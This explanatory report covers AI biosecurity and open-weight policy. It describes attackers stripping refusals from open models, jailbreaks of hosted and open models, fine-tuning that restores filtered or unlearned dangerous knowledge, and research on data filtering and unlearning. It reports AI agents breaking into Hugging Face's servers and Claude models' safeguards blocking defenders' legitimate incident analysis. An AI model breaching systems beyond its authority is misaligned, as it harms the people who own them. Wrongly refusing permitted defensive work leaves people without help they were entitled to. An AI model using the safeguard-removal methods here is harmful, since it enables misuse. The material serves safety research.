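No theft of a leading company's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have become public, but one could have happened without being disclosed or even detected. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never been made public, and the most persistent intrusions usually go undiscovered for years. A company that discovered a theft might also prefer not to disclose it, which is an argument for the reporting duty that Anthropic has proposed.

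A company's methods are harder to guard than its model weights, which are a single large file that it can secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines these methods, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private details of its technology. A rival could use such details to train a better model but would still have to pay for the training, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately.

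### Weights as a controlled export

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to bring weights under export controls on sensitive technology. The AI Diffusion Rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models, meaning those whose weights hadn't been published (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The category covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold hardly any model had reached at the time.

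The law firm Steptoe describes this as the first export control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it argued would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

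The announcement left the legal position unclear. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS said it would publish a formal notice of withdrawal and later a replacement, but gave no timetable. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that BIS hadn't specifically addressed what would happen to the control on weights. No general replacement for that control appears to have followed. The government has continued to restrict chips and rented computing power, and export controls applied to one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, for part of 2026.

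Export controls were designed for goods that someone has to ship. Customs officers in Taranto could seize Khan's centrifuge parts because the parts were in containers on a ship. A model can leave the country over an ordinary internet connection in 13 minutes, with no shipment to intercept. Export licensing also won't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a data centre and stealing a model.

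The 2025 rule would have required developers to get permission before sending a closed model to certain countries, but it didn't cover weights that a developer had published openly. Controls on weights also don't cover the answers that a hosted model sends abroad, and the distillation campaigns needed only those answers.

A licence requirement can still influence companies that obey the law. An American developer that wants to run its model in a foreign data centre has to copy the weights there, and the government could refuse permission or require certain security measures first. This would limit the number of places where a thief could find the weights. It would not protect copies inside the United States. To protect those, the government would have to set security standards for the companies that hold them.

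## Open-weight releases: gpt-oss, GLM and Kimi

Meta lost control of LLaMA's weights, but many developers now publish theirs on purpose. The consequences are much the same, except that a developer planning a release can first test how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 and concluded that the release would add little to existing risks. Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since, and the argument for releasing gpt-oss gets weaker as they accumulate.

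### What a developer gives up

A provider's filters, logs and account bans don't apply to people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. The model may still refuse some questions at first, but CAISI, which tests AI for the US government, warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around even safeguards that resist jailbreaks well.

Many people don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for copies that no longer refuse requests. Many of these are probably small models or near-duplicates, so the count is a poor measure of danger, but it does show that altered copies are easy to find.

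Hosted models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the nonprofit Far.ai tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, it discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred. But xAI and Google can still fix these weaknesses for every user.

Some control over the use of the largest open models is still possible. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each its weights take 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most users will therefore rent machines or pay a company to run the model for them. Such a company could filter requests and keep logs, but a customer who dislikes its rules can use the same model through another host.

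The French company Mistral has published a small classifier, Shieldstral, that checks text and images against plain-language rules. A hospital could put it in front of an open model to control what its staff can ask. It offers no protection against the person who installs the model, because that person can leave the classifier out.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers had usually judged an open model's safety by how often it refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. They therefore took the role of a group of attackers with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

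OpenAI first made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that refused almost nothing and kept its abilities. It then trained that version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to the web, and separately in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

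The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. In separate tests by SecureBio, the two were about equal. The biology version answered long written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at this weakness. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

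The team also tested whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, comparing it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, all from Chinese developers. The specially trained version was generally the strongest of the four, but often by a small margin. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1. On most tests, at least one of the other models matched or nearly matched the ordinary version of gpt-oss.

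This comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give the rival models the same dangerous training. But both the ordinary and the altered gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. For this test, specialists wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory and had never seen online, then described what would happen if someone made a mistake. The conclusion that gpt-oss added little may therefore be less true of practical troubleshooting, which is close to what a novice most needs help with.

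The 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices could use o3, suggests that an open model about as capable would not have given many beginners the skills of a virologist, though the trial was too small to rule out that such a model would help them substantially. Wallace and colleagues also admit that a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did by using more data, better tools or the weapons-related documents that OpenAI had removed from the model's training text.

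### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's decision relied partly on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If an attacker can already get the same help from DeepSeek's model, withholding gpt-oss protects nobody and deprives honest users of a useful model. This argument applies the idea of uplift, with other models as the baseline instead of a search engine. It seems sound as an account of what a single release changes.

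The trouble is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that a model becomes seriously helpful to a weapons maker at 60 points on some scale, that the best open model scores 40, and that every developer considers an increase of three points too small to matter. After seven such releases, the best open model scores

40 + 7 × 3 = 61

and has crossed the line, although no developer added more than three points. The numbers are invented, but Wallace and colleagues warn of the same outcome. They write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach High or even critical levels "without any clear step change improvements".

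OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 in 2025, but by 2026 the baseline had moved, and the developers of Beam compared their model's help to novices with that of Kimi K3. A careful developer can't prevent this, since the least careful one may set the new baseline. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for testing open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

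Comparison with hosted models has a different weakness, which is that it can understate how much an open model adds. OpenAI tested a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks, but the public never had that version. As filters on hosted models improve, attackers can get less from them, so a similar open model adds more.

A fixed ceiling on how dangerous a published model can be would avoid the problem of the rising baseline, since a developer would not exceed it even if its rivals had. The ceiling is most useful before anyone has crossed it. The marginal argument is correct once one such model is public, because withholding a second then achieves little. A developer about to publish the strongest open model therefore has much more reason to test it thoroughly than a developer that is catching up.

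### GLM-5.2 and Kimi in 2026

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. The Next Web reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. Zhipu had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

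A refusal rate of zero matters less for an open model than for a hosted one, because a determined user could have removed the refusals anyway. It matters more for people who wouldn't take that trouble. It also means that any company hosting GLM-5.2 without its own filter may offer the same help to all its customers.

Steph Guerra's team at RAND found that open models are comparable with the leading hosted ones and have safeguards that are cheap to remove. The team thinks many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove its safeguards. Guerra also says that nobody has a good way to test the whole path from a model's answer to an attack, so researchers rely on assessments of particular steps.

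Specialised biology software normally takes training to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps on a computer, could begin to use such software and might lower the expertise a person needs. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), the most successful model in the study was GLM-5.1, an open-weight model. But the ranking partly reflects willingness to do the tasks, since Anthropic's models refused most of them. Grok also often failed because of a simple misunderstanding that a human user could have cleared up.

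Kimi's safeguards also failed in a test by the security company Mindgard, and the models then discussed biological weapons and offered further ideas of their own. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that the researchers did not establish whether any of the information would work. The test is therefore weak evidence about uplift, though it is good evidence about the safeguards. Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings and welcomed outside testing.

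### What a lag of four months means

The four-month estimate that Marshall and colleagues cite comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are similar. In hacking, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old, and in overall ability it matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months old.

The gap can be much wider for a particular skill. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports on a joint UK and US test of how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. No comparable public figure seems to exist for biology alone,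 so four months is only a rough guide to when an open model will match a restricted one in biology.

If a company restricts a dangerous ability in its hosted model, people who can't get past the restriction have to wait for an open model to catch up:

delay = date of the first open model with the same ability − date of the hosted model

The delay lasts until the first open developer releases a model with the ability. Suppose three open developers would reach it after four, six and nine months. If the fastest withholds its weights, the delay grows from four months to six, and if the second does too, it grows to nine. One company's restraint therefore adds only the time until the next company's release, which may be very short when several are close together.

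In August 2026, Zhipu limited access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model had scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Zhipu delayed publishing the weights because of the risk of hacking. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Zhipu, but Zhipu's delay suggests that it saw some danger too.

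In the four months or so between the release of a hosted model and a comparable downloadable one, software companies can find and repair many flaws. But defences against biological attack take longer to build, and RAND (2026) expects some of the safeguards it recommends to take years. The delay also gives governments some warning, because they can test the best hosted models to learn roughly what anyone may soon be able to download. It may grow if American limits on computing power slow Chinese developers.

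### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories at the start. The number soon passed 70 and was above 270 by 3 August. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent the US from banning or limiting open models on safety grounds.

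Part of the letter's argument is about cost and independence. A university or small company can adapt an open model without paying the highest prices for every task, and can keep its data on its own machines. No provider can later raise the price, withdraw the model or change what it refuses. Biologists experienced such a change when Anthropic diverted almost all their questions to a weaker model at the launch of Claude Fable 5. Open weights also help scientists in countries where Anthropic blocks access.

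Outside researchers also need weights. To test whether unlearning had deleted knowledge from a Llama model, researchers had to train the model further, and the knowledge returned. A provider of hosted models might allow such an experiment, but could also refuse or set conditions. The signatories argue that wide access lets many more people find a model's faults and develop safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If one of those models has a hidden fault, outsiders may be unable to detect it.

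The best practical example of open models helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it (CBS News). Hugging Face then used open models, among them GLM-5.2, to help with the investigation. The defenders needed a model that complied with almost any request, a trait SaferAI saw as a danger in GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

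### The replies

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He points out that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't, so giving both the same model may help the gang more. He thinks developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. A trusted access programme could have given Hugging Face's investigators a hosted model with fewer restrictions. But they would have had to enrol before the attack, which small organisations are the least likely to have done.

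Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thinks the opposite is at least as likely, CBS News reports. Both sides may be partly right, because researchers can learn a lot about safeguards from open models, but what they learn won't protect a copy whose owner has removed the safeguards.

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But its security argument is mainly about software, and it doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. A defender with a strong model can find a software flaw and distribute a fix before anyone exploits it. Open models can help vaccine researchers too, but testing, manufacturing and administering a vaccine takes far longer than installing a software update. The claim that defenders need whatever attackers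 have is therefore much less convincing for biology.

Some companies have a commercial interest in open models and others in closed ones. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, so they gain when more organisations run their own models. Anthropic sells closed models and did not sign. Google and OpenAI did, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes, although most of their models are closed. Their support is harder to explain by commercial interest, but both also publish some open models and would lose little if the strongest models stayed closed.

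### Ways to hold back

A developer can publish some things and withhold others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for this selective openness, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, suggests treating abilities differently according to their danger. It proposes suppressing help with evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, while some other skills, such as running laboratory robots, could be offered through tiers of access. Tiers work for a hosted model, but once a skill is in published weights, everyone who downloads them has it. For an open release, the developer would have to remove the ability or leave the relevant knowledge out of training.

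Governments have done little so far to require this. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of leading models for hacking risk did not cover open models. China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged support for open-source AI in a July 2026 conference speech and also called for monitoring and emergency response systems.

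An American ban on publishing weights would be a weak remedy on its own, because it could not stop Chinese companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, that much of this use was hard to track, and that the United States had no open alternative competitive in price and performance. The committee recommended building one, which might reduce dependence on China, but a strong American open model would raise the baseline as much as a Chinese one.

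CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, instead wants the US government to act directly against China's AI developers. If this slowed them, restrictions on hosted models would remain effective for longer. But such action would also make it harder to agree on common limits with China, and RAND finds that several of the safeguards it proposes lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

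RAND's strategy combines safeguards for open models with screening of people who buy biological materials, early warning of outbreaks and better ways to trace an attack to its source. These measures apply equally to someone with a downloaded model, who still has to obtain the materials.

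## Deep Ignorance: training a model without the dangerous text

Filters around a model can't protect published weights, so a developer may instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology. The models trained without it showed much less knowledge of the subject, and extra training gave them that knowledge far more slowly than it restores knowledge that a developer has only suppressed. Later studies suggest that somebody with the right data could still add such knowledge cheaply.

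### A keyword list and a classifier

The main training text contained about 410 million documents, far too many for experts to read, so researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford filtered it in two stages.

The researchers first had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training text. This step took almost no compute because it only involved looking up words. A small classifier then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material, and the researchers excluded any document with an estimated probability above about 1%.

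Building and running both stages took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and training one model took 3.14 × 10²². The filter therefore added

2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83%

to the computing cost. A larger model would probably make the share smaller still, because the cost of filtering a given text doesn't depend on the size of the model that later trains on it.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers either filtered the text through both stages or removed every document that failed the keyword test. They repeated a small part of the filtered text to reach the same total, so that these models wouldn't do worse just because they had less training.

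### The WMDP questions

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions from 2024. Specialists wrote the questions about material that is closely related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself. The biology part has 1,273 questions on subjects such as virology, the history of biological weapons and laboratory methods for modifying viruses. Most studies of filtering and unlearning use WMDP, which makes their results easier to compare.

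Many of the questions can be answered correctly without knowing the subject. Each has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models got more than half of the questions right without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never sees the four answers together. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice.

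| Test | No filter | Keyword list only | Keyword list and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| WMDP biology, answers assessed separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

The models trained on filtered data did no better than guessing when they couldn't compare the answer options. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they still scored about ten points above guessing, perhaps because the wording of the options contained some clues. Filtering had little effect on scores on the general tests.

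WMDP tests factual knowledge, the kind that leaks most easily and probably helps a weapons maker least. It doesn't test whether a model can assemble a plan, find the mistake in one, interpret a photograph of a failed experiment or use biological software, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A low score is more informative, because a model that lacks the basic facts of a subject will struggle to correct somebody's plan. However, even the unfiltered model was weak. The researchers stopped training when it reached about 50% on the full set of biology questions, while Llama 3.1, a Meta model of similar size, scores 72%.

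### Ten thousand steps of further training

The researchers then tested whether someone who downloads a filtered model could teach it the missing material. They fine-tuned the models on papers about the excluded subjects for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. In each step, the training program reads a small batch of text and adjusts the weights once. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the material at the end, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as more than ten times better than the best methods that alter a finished model.

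They also point out that 10,000 steps isn't many. Anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more, and their own tests took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect finding suitable text to be harder. The WMDP questions and accompanying collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and those papers are fairly harmless. Gathering dangerous material would take more expertise, though nobody knows how much of that material a model would need.

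If they are right, filtering mainly hinders people who don't already have the dangerous documents. A state with a weapons programme has its own documents and could train the model on them. A small group without expertise would have to find them first, and once it had them, it might gain less from a model that repeats them.

### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

Suppose a model has learned 1,000 facts about viruses and its developer has then trained it not to reveal them. Training it further on text about ten of these facts may be enough to undo the suppression, and the other 990 come back too because they were still in the weights. If the model never learned the facts, training it on the same text teaches it roughly those ten. It may infer a few more, but somebody has to supply most of the rest.

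*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports the view that safety training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. O'Brien and colleagues found good evidence for this when they fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the excluded biology. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. The researchers had also treated an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text, and this model quickly regained its ability to answer the questions. The articles could hardly have taught it much about biological threats, so the knowledge must have survived the treatment.

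Many unlearning methods also work on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes as it reads. One of the best known, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model to make this quantity small:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

- x_f is text on the subject that the model should forget, and x_r is text on subjects that it should keep.
- h(x) is the list of activations that the model produces for a text at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the list that it produced before unlearning.
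- u is a random direction, and c sets how far the activations should move along it.
- α sets how much weight the method gives to preserving everything else.

The first term pushes the activations for forbidden text towards meaningless values, and the second keeps the activations for other text as they were. Neither term rewards the model for erasing a fact. Training can satisfy both by disrupting the activations for forbidden text, and a little fine-tuning can undo that disruption.

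Rathi and Radford (2026) saw this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* when they compared RMU with filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. At first, the RMU model predicted this text much worse than the filtered models did, but it improved steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved more gradually.

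However, Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for filtering than *Deep Ignorance* did. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the filtering of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The two teams used different models, subjects, unlearning methods and measures. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by relearning its vocabulary and style, without learning many facts, so knowledge may return more slowly than Rathi and Radford's measure suggests.

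### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford got a better result with a classifier that marks individual tokens instead of whole documents. A harmless news report may contain one dangerous sentence, and a developer that filters whole documents has to keep the sentence or lose the report. The stricter version of their filter replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which the model is never trained to predict.

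For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, undoing this took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Rathi and Radford also expressed the loss of ability as wasted computing:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The slowdown was about 30-fold for the document filter and over 7,000-fold for the token filter. An unfiltered model would therefore have needed less than 1/7,000 of the computing to match the token-filtered model in medicine. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. In one free-response answer, a token-filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

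Rathi and Radford's results with the strict token filter suggest that a model doesn't need to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it didn't noticeably refuse more of the other questions. They think a model can easily separate text of a kind it has seen from text of a kind it hasn't. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

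### What Anthropic's 33% means

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33% reduction in harmful abilities. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the 33% figure does not mean that the model answered a third fewer dangerous questions correctly.

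The larger figure measures how far each model was above the 25% that guessing would give:

share of ability kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 67%

so the filter removed the other 33%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would get 337 right and the filtered one 308. But a model that knew nothing would still get about 250 right, so many of those correct answers were luck. If a model knows some answers and guesses blindly at the rest, 337 correct answers mean that it knew about 116, because a quarter of the other 884 is 221. In the same way, 308 correct answers mean that it knew about 77. The fall from 116 to 77 is a third.

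This correction for guessing is reasonable, but it turns a small difference into a large percentage. Anthropic gives a margin of 0.4 points on each accuracy. If those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%. The result is also weak evidence about leading models, since the unfiltered model in this test apparently knew only about one answer in nine. By the same formula, the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 43% of the ability on multiple choice and 93% when the models couldn't compare the answers, though on a different selection of questions.

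Chen and colleagues also compared several classifiers on artificial documents. The most accurate was a large model that judged each document against written rules. It was too expensive to run on all the training text, so they used it only to check what a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on the text filtered this way knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect this happened because real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Using the small classifier alone worked better and caused no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science or general knowledge. They didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

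### Virus sequences and protein models

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of prose. Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, can help researchers predict what a change in a genome will do. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, other animals and plants). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins for similar reasons.

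Other researchers had already fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes left out of its training data and improved some of its dual-use abilities. They couldn't tell how much of the lost ability this recovered, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against. In October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues solved this by training both filtered and unfiltered models (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

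They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The training program hides some of the letters and the model learns to predict them, much as a language model predicts words. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and compared four filters that each removed everything the narrower ones did:

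- proteins from viruses that infect humans;
- proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote;
- proteins from all viruses;
- proteins from all viruses, along with close relatives from other organisms.

The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the entries and the widest 4.8%. The researchers then tested each model on viral and non-viral proteins, measuring how well it predicted hidden letters, ranked the effects of mutations and identified which parts of a folded protein touch.

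Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, models trained without any viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at ranking viral mutations, but 99% as much at ranking mutations in other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%.

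The loss was also uneven. In the 3-billion-parameter model, about three-quarters of the loss in predicting hidden letters came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered model was best at these, so filtering had more ability to remove. On mutations in the influenza family, the filtered model was almost as good as the unfiltered one. An average over all viruses can therefore show a large loss even when the filter has little effect on a virus that worries people.

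Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability at every model size, though it made the models very slightly worse at non-viral proteins. The most expensive case, restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden letters, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so restoring much larger models might be considerably more expensive.

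Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, which is in the same range. But most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, so the shortage of suitable data that O'Brien and colleagues hope will hold people back barely exists here. The researchers think it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the data. One of their findings makes controlling the data look more promising. A model trained on some virus families didn't become much better at families it had never seen, so withholding data on a family should withhold much of the ability too.

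The study has its own limits. The researchers trained each model only once, for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and the ESM-2 design is relatively poor at viral proteins anyway. They also measured predictions about proteins, and no existing test shows how such predictions translate into the ability to make a dangerous virus.

### DETER

If later training can teach a model what filtering kept out, a developer might try to make that knowledge harder to learn. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents full of false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would interfere with true ones. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

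Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success in November with a simpler idea. They train the model on filtered text and, at regular intervals, use some of the removed documents to push it the other way. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

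Here θ is the model's weights, L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that increases L fastest. The number η sets the size of an ordinary step, and c makes the suppression step larger. The minus sign in the first line makes the model better at predicting the remaining text, while the plus sign in the second makes it worse at predicting medical text. The researchers removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one suppression step on documents from the most medical 5%.

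They then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about one billion parameters.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
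| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage grew quickly with model size, from about three times at 113 million parameters to over 13 times at 521 million. The largest model's predictions of ordinary text hardly suffered, but it became worse at biology questions, somewhat more so than with filtering alone.

Glarou and Jaggi point out that the amounts are small in absolute terms. Two million tokens are only 0.01% of the model's training data. The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering come to roughly 75,000 words, about the length of a novel. That is too little text to teach a model the contents of the medical literature, so the fine-tuning must mostly have restored the vocabulary and style of medical papers, or drawn out knowledge that the filter had missed.

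The factor of 20 may therefore not apply to knowledge that someone could use. When the researchers continued fine-tuning and tested the models on medical questions, the DETER model still did worse than the document-filtered one. But by the end it did no worse than the token-filtered one, having lost its large lead over that method. Combining DETER with token filtering might work better than either alone, but Glarou and Jaggi haven't tested this.

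### When the user supplies the text

A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it if the prompt supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Many chatbots can search the web, so a user may not have to find the text themselves.

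This weakness is less serious if the user could have read the same page. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model offers limited uplift, since a person could use the search tool directly. Like the claim that everything is on the internet anyway, this argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a plan.

Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied summaries and worked well alongside filtering. But no combination of safeguards in the study worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

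The same weakness could be useful for hosted models. A provider could filter the training text for everyone and keep the dual-use papers in a separate database open only to requests from vetted scientists. Trusted access programmes would then control access to those documents, which the provider could change or withdraw at any time.

### The science that filters remove

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged in tests were unwanted. The list included terms such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", which are common in ordinary medical texts.

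The share of mistakes was probably higher in real training text, because more than a third of the test documents were unwanted and such documents are much rarer on the web. The keyword list alone removed 8.4% of the main training text, or about 35 million documents. When the researchers had the classifier check these documents and removed only those it rated more likely than not to be a problem, the share removed fell to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight out of nine documents that the keyword list removed were harmless.

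This loss barely affects scores on general tests because they contain few questions about virology. A vaccine researcher would notice it more. For example, ESM3-open is substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins because of its filter, and such predictions could help a health authority recognise a dangerous new strain.

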